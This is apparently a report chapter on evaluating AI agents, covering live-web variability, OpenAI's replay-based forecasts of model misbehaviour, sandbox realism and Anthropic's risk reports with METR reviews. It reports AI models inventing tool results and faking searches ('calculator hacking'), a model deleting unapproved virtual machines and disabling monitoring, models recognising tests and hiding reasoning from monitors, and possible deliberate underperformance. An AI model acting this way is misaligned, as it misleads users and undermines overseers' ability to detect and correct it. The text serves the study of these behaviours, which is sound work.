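On the live web, runs can differ even if no agent has left anything behind. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that an agent's location, the time of day and temporary server changes can affect a comparison. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the correct answer to a task may change, and that websites increasingly try to block automated visitors.

Changes to live websites may have little effect on results over short periods. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its tests on live websites three times with two models, and the standard deviation between runs never exceeded 1.4 percentage points. Its method's smallest advantage in those tests was 8.2 points, so changes to the websites can't explain the result.

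Changes to live web pages matter more over weeks. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' claims against the live pages they cite. When its makers judged the same saved answers again later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. The cited pages had changed in the meantime. New runs, judged soon after they finished, showed no such decline, and the agents' ranking stayed the same. A developer who judged one agent's answers immediately and a rival's three weeks later could mistake the six-point drop for a difference in ability.

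The remedy is to run two agents on the same task at the same time, from the same location and with separate accounts, and to compare their results task by task. Most changes in the web then affect both agents alike. For these paired results, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which both agents succeed or both fail.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and one solves 66 while the other solves 60. If they differ on only six tasks, all solved by the first agent, McNemar's test with continuity correction gives a statistic of 4.17, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If they differ on 40 tasks, with 23 solved only by the first agent and 17 only by the second, the statistic is 0.63, and the same six-point gap could easily be chance. Pairing fails if the agents interfere with each other, for example by both trying to book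 the last seat on a flight.

Seeded simulators give up the live web for conditions that repeat exactly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites. A number called a seed determines every user profile, product and message, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so two agents given the same seed face the same test. However, if an agent also behaves identically each time, as some open models can when testers turn off their randomness, a hundred runs with one seed count as only one replicate.

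New seeds change what a simulated shop sells but not how the shop works. The 1,800 tasks come from ten environments, so they provide only ten replicates for a claim about websites in general. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing the same agent on several saved versions of the web from different dates, as a compromise between simulators and the live web. Testers can reproduce each version exactly, and comparing results across versions shows how much they depend on the date. Each saved version counts as one replicate of the web, no matter how many tasks the agent attempts in it.

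## Forecasting misbehaviour from replayed conversations

AI developers can check whether a test correctly predicts a model's behaviour in deployment by recording the predictions, releasing the model and counting what it does. Running the test more times can't show this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this check for several of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, replays the openings of real past conversations and has a new model continue them, to forecast how it will behave after release.

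### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and a deployed model. They pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to that point. The new model then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to ChatGPT's.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any it finds and write instructions for an AI grader to recognise each kind. They then freeze the instructions and use the share of replies the grader flags as their forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rate it flags with the forecast.

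The openings are a random sample of real use, so the flagged share estimates the real rate. OpenAI's usual safety test doesn't estimate that rate, because it consists of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts in that test, but the grader flagged about 63 of every 100,000 replies to real users as harassment.

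The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of content or advice that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models came out. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the team couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit them, but the final versions came too late to influence the release.

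### Good at large changes, no better overall

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to use the results of the difficult prompts, and the other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

The difficult prompts covered only nine categories. Over the three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and the prompts in nine.

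Across all three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for predictions that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

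| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
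| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller typical error, with a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases might correspond to 10 actual cases.

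For the main registered test, the team scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation beat GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of the 20 categories but did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). Its large gain on tool results did not make up for its losses on false facts and calculator hacking. The average had first favoured the simulation because the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates seem less accurate than they were.

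The simulation did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this result as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours using the old rates as the prediction. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight. However, the old rates are by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. A developer can reasonably treat a large predicted change as a warning, but calculator hacking shows that a large change can't be ruled out when none is predicted.

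The team also looked for kinds of misaligned behaviour that were not on its list. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none, which supports the team's registered prediction that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000. This inference assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. The only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, a behaviour new in GPT-5.1, which the team found an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so it is weak evidence of how well an audit finds rarer behaviour.

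### Different conversations or different surroundings

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, the team also simulated GPT-5.4 with openings from its own conversations after release. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and P the real rate, then

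F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

The model and its simulated surroundings are the same in F and S, so F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations. S and P use conversations from the same period, so S/P measures how faithful the simulated surroundings are. The two errors can cancel. If F/S is 2 and S/P is 0.5, then F/P is 1 and the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

Surroundings that didn't match the real ones accounted for most of the worst errors. With perfectly matched surroundings, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own. They have since corrected this.

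Errors of this kind are artifacts of enclosure. A developer can measure them without releasing anything, by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its real record, and can sometimes correct for them. The simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000 replies, both lower than the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a forecast for GPT-5.4 of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. The correction works only when the simulation is off by a similar factor for both models, and for sexual content it would have made the forecast worse.

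Conversations change even while the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more between weeks under one model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues took their conversation openings from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

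### Whether the model notices the replay

Replayed conversations give a model few signs that it is in a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For every group of standard tests, including coding tasks and mathematics questions, the figure was at least 98.9%. The format often made these tests recognisable, for example with an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

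The model's written reasoning showed a similar contrast. In 0.12% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, compared with 62 to 76% of runs in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. In the simulation, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

Automated audits do much worse, even when they start with the first message of a real coding session, probably because an auditor still invents the rest. In audits that start this way, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that combining critique refinement with the real coding harness did not reliably beat whichever of the two worked better alone.

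The awareness results come from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversations may detect earlier replies that it would not have written.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the very harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model make up the tools' responses, as in an automated audit, but gave it four sources of help:

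- the original session, including any tool failures, so that it could repeat or adapt the real responses;
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands;
- a database of how tools had responded in other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared real and simulated endings of the same session. The realism win rate was 11.6% when the second model had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

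GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and served as the judge, so it may have overlooked flaws that another model would notice. The team also used only sessions for which it had the complete code. The original session helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, so the simulation may be least reliable for behaviour the old model never tried, which is often what a developer most wants to know about.

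OpenAI has since used the method before releasing newer models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed internal coding sessions with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model for real work. In one case, a user had allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

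This agreement is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast how agents will behave. The check is not fully independent, because some of the openings came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge picked the simulated ending in 42% of pairs, so the tools were a little less convincing than in the earlier experiment.

OpenAI found that, for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, its simulation of GPT-5.5 typically came within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates for disallowed content and within a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the company could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because it had changed the simulation since then. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version of the simulation and running it again after release.

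In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The company's graders had relied on such information to identify misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the drop in flags could have come from graders missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI's evidence that Astra reveals less in its reasoning comes mainly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary coding tasks may be small.

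### Public conversations for outside testers

Only the company that runs a chatbot can replay its users' private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use public ones instead, Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older OpenAI models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

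Replaying old conversations can reveal new faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking on the openings of WildChat conversations about as often as it had with real users, although the models in the original conversations predated the fault. But forecasting errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

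Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also tested with Petri, the automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri puts models in invented high-stakes situations and WildChat consists of everyday chat. The researchers don't know whether everyday behaviour is a good guide to behaviour under pressure, or whether Petri's overall scores depend largely on common faults, such as going along with bad requests. If the scores do depend largely on common faults, neither ranking would show which model is safest in an emergency.

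The judge may have favoured OpenAI's own models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 might have the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### What replay cannot forecast

The main study left out most agent traffic, including Codex, business accounts and software that uses OpenAI's API. It also left out conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Its results are therefore strongest for ordinary chat.

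The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the user never answers it. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders looked for faults they could identify in a single reply, so this finding may not apply to problems that build over many turns, such as a model that gives in a little more each time a user insists.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) follows agents for longer. It rebuilds the user's request, files and software from records of real coding sessions, then has the tested agent do the task from that starting point. The tasks are more varied than those in SWE-bench. However, it scores the quality of the finished work, so it does not forecast how often an agent will misbehave.

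People also change how they use a model once they learn what it can do. GPT-5.4 was similar enough to GPT-5.2 that old conversations were still a fair guide to how people would use it. A model that could suddenly run a business would attract requests that appear in no earlier conversation, and Williams and colleagues caution that they have not shown the method would work after such a jump.

Replay also cannot measure very rare disasters. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their share of real use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is risky, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 of those. A random sample would contain about one failure in ten million conversations, whereas replaying 10,000 risky openings should produce about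 ten. Multiplying the failure rate in the risky sample by the share of conversations that are risky gives the overall rate. But the tester has to know which conversations are risky, and a new ability may make previously harmless conversations risky.

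## Matching the realism of a test to the claim

A sandbox can be realistic enough for one claim and useless for another, so the tester has to choose the claim before deciding what to make realistic. Deployment simulation needs a random sample of real conversations because it forecasts how often a model will misbehave. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can break into a company's network doesn't need that sample, but does need a network with the right defences.

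### From a result to a claim

Singh and colleagues treat a sandbox as a bounded experiment on a stand-in for the deployed system. They want testers to report results in a fixed form that states what property the system had, in which sandbox and scenarios, under what assumptions, how it was measured, and with how much uncertainty. Such a result supports a claim about deployment but doesn't prove it.

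The assumptions answer six questions:

- Fidelity: which features of deployment does the sandbox reproduce?
- Coverage: which situations, faults and attacks does the test include?
- Observability: what can the tester measure, and what stays hidden?
- Containment: what limits the harm if the agent misbehaves or the sandbox fails?
- Transfer: why should the result hold outside the sandbox?
- Governance: who can audit the evidence, and how does it feed into decisions about risk?

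On this account, sandbox results mislead when testers leave an assumption unstated and readers fill in the most favourable one. If a developer reports that an agent never leaked a password in 500 tasks, readers tend to assume that it had a chance to leak one in some of those tasks.

To judge how far the evidence supports a claim, Singh and colleagues grade it as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong on each dimension that matters. Evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent. The support for a deployment claim D is then the lowest of these grades:

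E(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

Here e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the claim. Singh and colleagues call this the weakest-link rule.

They apply it to the claim that an agent can safely act on a user's real accounts because it did well in two sandboxes, WebArena (a set of web applications that testers host themselves) and ToolSandbox (which imitates software tools).

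| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Strong | Testers have a record of every tool call |
| Reproducibility | Strong | The tasks are fixed and testers can replay them |
| Containment | Weak | The sandboxes do not model an agent's authority over real accounts |
| Attacks | Weak | The tasks rarely include hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent |
| Transfer to real consequences | Weak | Actions through imitation tools have no irreversible effects |
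| Consequences for real accounts | Absent | No real accounts are at stake |

Safety on real accounts depends mainly on the last four rows, so support for the claim is rated Absent, however high the agent's score. The score still shows that the agent can complete these tasks with these tools. Better records or more tasks of the same kind would not change the rating, because they would only strengthen dimensions that are already strong.

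More realism doesn't always help. SWaT is a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and sensors. Singh and colleagues grade the claim that a program which detects most attacks on SWaT would protect a real plant. They rate the evidence Strong on six dimensions but the claim only Weakly supported, because the tests cover one plant and a fixed set of attacks. Researchers would need to test other plants and other attacks to strengthen the claim.

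The verdict depends on which dimensions the analyst considers necessary. Safety standards constrain that choice for cars and industrial equipment, but no such standard exists for agents that use tools. Singh and colleagues accept that this makes their verdict on agents easier to dispute. The rule also misses any necessary condition that nobody lists, such as the carbon dioxide supply that the bottles of lake water lacked.

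The rule is also less conservative than Singh and colleagues say, because it does not account for how doubts add up. If a claim needs five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. A claim with five Moderate grades can therefore be much less certain than a claim with one Moderate grade and four Strong ones, although the rule rates them equally. The rule is more useful for finding where extra work would be wasted than for measuring how much to trust a result.

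### Comparing models and comparing products

Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can interpret a score until the tester says what is competing. A comparison of models needs matched conditions. In a comparison of complete agents, the makers can choose the prompts, memory and tools, and the tester may give the agents access to the live web. A third kind of test, for robustness, keeps the competitor the same and varies its conditions according to a plan announced beforehand.

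Motor racing also has both controlled and realistic tests. Engineers can compare two engines on a test bench under set loads, whereas a Formula 1 lap time depends on the engine, but also on the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap doesn't prove the car has a better engine.

Matching the conditions for two models takes more than giving them the same tasks. In a long task, the record of earlier steps may outgrow the amount of text a model can take in, and a model can fail because its harness dropped a fact needed for the task. A provider's content filter may also block a request before it reaches the model, and a grader that checks only answers will count this as the model's failure. These effects are experimental faults when the test compares models, but they belong in a comparison of products because customers buy the harness and filter along with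 the model.

The two kinds of comparison can give opposite rankings without either being wrong. Suppose one company's agent, built on model A, scores 70 on the live web, and a rival's agent, built on model B, scores 66. In a shared harness with saved web pages, A scores 58 and B scores 63. A customer choosing between the two products should prefer the first company's, while an engineer building a new agent has some reason to start with B. Only the two results together suggest that the first company leads because of its harness or because its agent copes better with live websites.

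The result of a matched comparison holds only for the conditions tested, so the engineer might find that B does worse than A in her own harness. Running both models in several harnesses would show how much their ranking depends on the harness.

### Four kinds of experiment in economics

Economists have moved from laboratory to field experiments, the opposite direction from a sandbox tester who gives up live access. Laboratory experiments' share of articles in the *American Economic Review* has fallen by more than half since 2000, while field experiments have multiplied. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, argues that economists are wrong to treat this shift as evidence against laboratory experiments. He distinguishes four designs by who takes part, where, and whether they know they are being studied.

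| Design | Subjects | Setting | Do they know? | What can separate the result from the everyday effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Usually students | Built by the researcher | Yes | Subjects, setting, awareness, choice to take part |
| Artefactual field experiment | The group of interest, such as farmers | Built by the researcher | Yes | Setting, awareness, choice to take part |
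| Framed field experiment | The group of interest | Natural, with real stakes | Yes | Awareness, choice to take part |
| Natural field experiment | The group of interest | Natural, with real stakes | No | None of these |

List writes the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in everyday life as a sum:

τ(lab) − τ° = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Here τ is the average effect of the treatment, and τ° is its value among the people of interest in their ordinary surroundings. The four terms are the differences due to the subjects, the environment, awareness and participation. The participation term arises because people who agree to join a study may respond differently from those who refuse.

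Each design can identify something that the others can't. In a laboratory, a researcher can test a theory by setting the prices, information and choices that it specifies. An artefactual field experiment shows how farmers or professional bidders behave under the same laboratory conditions. A framed field experiment, in which people might do real work for real wages, shows how they behave in a natural setting when they know about the study. A natural field experiment gives the average effect in the market where it takes place.

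Moving from one design to the next also shows where a difference in results comes from. If farmers and students play the same game and respond differently, the difference comes from the subjects. The final step is less informative because it changes two things at once. When researchers don't announce a study, people don't know they are in it and haven't chosen to take part.

Awareness matters in List's model because people care about how they look as well as what they gain. The value of an action to a person is

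U = (1 − ψ)π + ψM

where π is the material payoff, M is the moral or social payoff, and ψ is the weight on M, which rises when people know that someone is studying them. Suppose keeping some money has π = 10 and M = 2, while giving part of it away has π = 6 and M = 10. Giving is the better choice only when ψ is above one third. Someone with ψ = 0.2 in private and 0.5 in a study will keep the money at home and give it away in the laboratory. The researcher would record generosity that the study itself had produced.

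Because its subjects don't know they are being studied, a natural field experiment is the best guide to what happens in its own market. But the researcher doesn't control most of the conditions there. She has to show that the subjects did not affect one another, that they received the treatment assigned to them, and that no outcomes went missing in a way that biased the result. In a laboratory she can arrange all three. Even a perfect natural field experiment on shoppers in Atlanta in 2026 also doesn't establish what the effect would be on shoppers in Phoenix in 2030.

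The awareness column is harder to apply to agents, because the tester doesn't fully control whether an agent recognises a test and may not know which runs this affected. List also assumes that awareness pushes people towards behaviour an observer would approve of. In agents it can push either way, as the steering experiments on QwQ and Qwen3 showed, so a tester can't assume that a sandbox result shows the agent's best behaviour and that it will behave worse in deployment.

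The nearest equivalent of a natural field experiment is to release two versions of an agent to randomly chosen users. The agent's work is real, so it has no test to detect. In a sandbox, a tester can resample the same moment dozens of times with one detail changed, which a release doesn't allow. Sandboxes and releases suit different claims, much as small enclosures and whole lakes did in the dispute over phosphorus.

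### What five claims need

The table sets out the requirements for five claims that developers commonly want to make.

| Claim | Realism required | Control required | What would defeat the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can do X | The obstacles that make X hard in deployment | Often a single run, with a record that shows how the agent succeeded | A leaked answer, an accidental flaw, or help that the agent would not have in deployment |
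| Model A beats model B | Tasks and a harness like those of the intended use | The same harness, environment and budget for both, and many shared tasks | A harness that suits one model better, or a ranking that depends on a few tasks |
| Cause C changes the behaviour | The process through which C acts, and whatever that process draws from outside | Runs that differ only in C, in several scenarios | Something else that changed along with C, such as the signs of a test |
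| The behaviour occurs at rate R in deployment | A representative sample of real requests, with lifelike users and tools | Grading fixed in advance, enough independent runs, and a check against real use | A change in what users ask for, unfaithful surroundings, or an agent that acts differently in tests |
| The behaviour will not occur | Every kind of situation that could bring it out, including rare and new ones | Evidence that the test would have revealed the behaviour | One real case, a situation nobody tried, or an agent that hid the behaviour |

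A test designed for one row is often poor evidence for another. OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts can show that a model still fails, but not how often it fails with real users. Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7's attack isolated the effect of a notice forbidding access, but they can't show how often such attacks would happen in deployment.

An unrealistic test can be good enough to support a claim about ability if the tester knows whether it is harder or easier than deployment. Success in a harder sandbox is strong evidence that the agent can do the job, and failure in an easier one is evidence that it can't. For example, an agent that cannot take over a simulated network with no defenders probably can't take over the same network with a security team watching. The agent must fail because it lacks the ability in question, though, unlike the model that got stuck in Cooling Tower's office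 computers.

The same method is harder to use for testing an agent's inclinations, because making misbehaviour more tempting than it would ever be in deployment also makes the test easier to recognise. If the agent behaves well, the tester can't tell whether it resisted the temptation or recognised the test.

### One success and many clean runs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5's out-of-scope actions affected real people and organisations. A single run with such actions would have been enough to show that the model can take them, but clean results in every run would not have shown that it never would.

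Part of this asymmetry is logical, since one example proves that something is possible, while no list of examples proves that it is impossible. The rest comes from what the test might have missed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that harmless models always pass the test. A model with the tendency also passes half the time, because it recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

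(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

A pass would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.6% if the test would catch 95% of dangerous models, but only to 9.1% if it would catch 10% of them. A single confirmed dangerous act shows that the model is dangerous, whatever the test's sensitivity.

A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If the two tests fail independently, passing both lowers the 5.3% to 2.7%. If the model uses the same clue to identify both as tests, the second pass adds nothing. A developer who wants to argue that a model will not do something therefore learns more by planting the fault in a similar model and checking whether the test finds it than by rerunning the test on a model that keeps passing. That evidence is still limited, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

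Developers can make three arguments that a model will not cause a disaster: it is unable to, it has no tendency to, or safeguards would stop it. These arguments need different tests and fail for different reasons.

### A risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that serious undiscovered misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

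The report gives four arguments for its claim about undiscovered misalignment. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each lead it to conclude that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with adversarially designed training and the training of these particular models each lead it to conclude that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely. Together, the four arguments are supposed to show that it is very unlikely.

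The four arguments are separate lines of evidence and the claim doesn't need every one of them, so the weakest-link rule doesn't apply here. Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they could not all be wrong for the same reason, but these four might all be. Models that recognise tests could have made the alignment tests look too reassuring, and probably part of the experience with earlier models too. Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

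Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

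The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. That is reasonable, because a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its goals and however poor the monitoring. Given their doubts about detection, the absence of alarming findings in Anthropic's tests did little to establish that the models were safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

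METR had raised a related problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness may have reduced. In the calculation above, lower sensitivity means that a test catches half of dangerous models instead of 95%.

Training may reduce the sensitivity further. If developers train models on situations like those in a test, the test can stop separating safe models from unsafe ones, because the models may behave well only in such situations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. She adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

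Limited ability is easier to test than good intentions. A tester can remove obstacles, give the agent better tools and more time, and see whether it still fails. The main worry is that the agent fails on purpose. Anthropic concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Arguments from limited ability also expire, because they apply only to the models tested, and a more capable model needs a new argument. They become harder to make once models pass almost everything. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models already pass almost everything in the company's best task-based tests for automated research, so those tests can no longer show where the models' limits are.

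METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after an assessment in which it had access to a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
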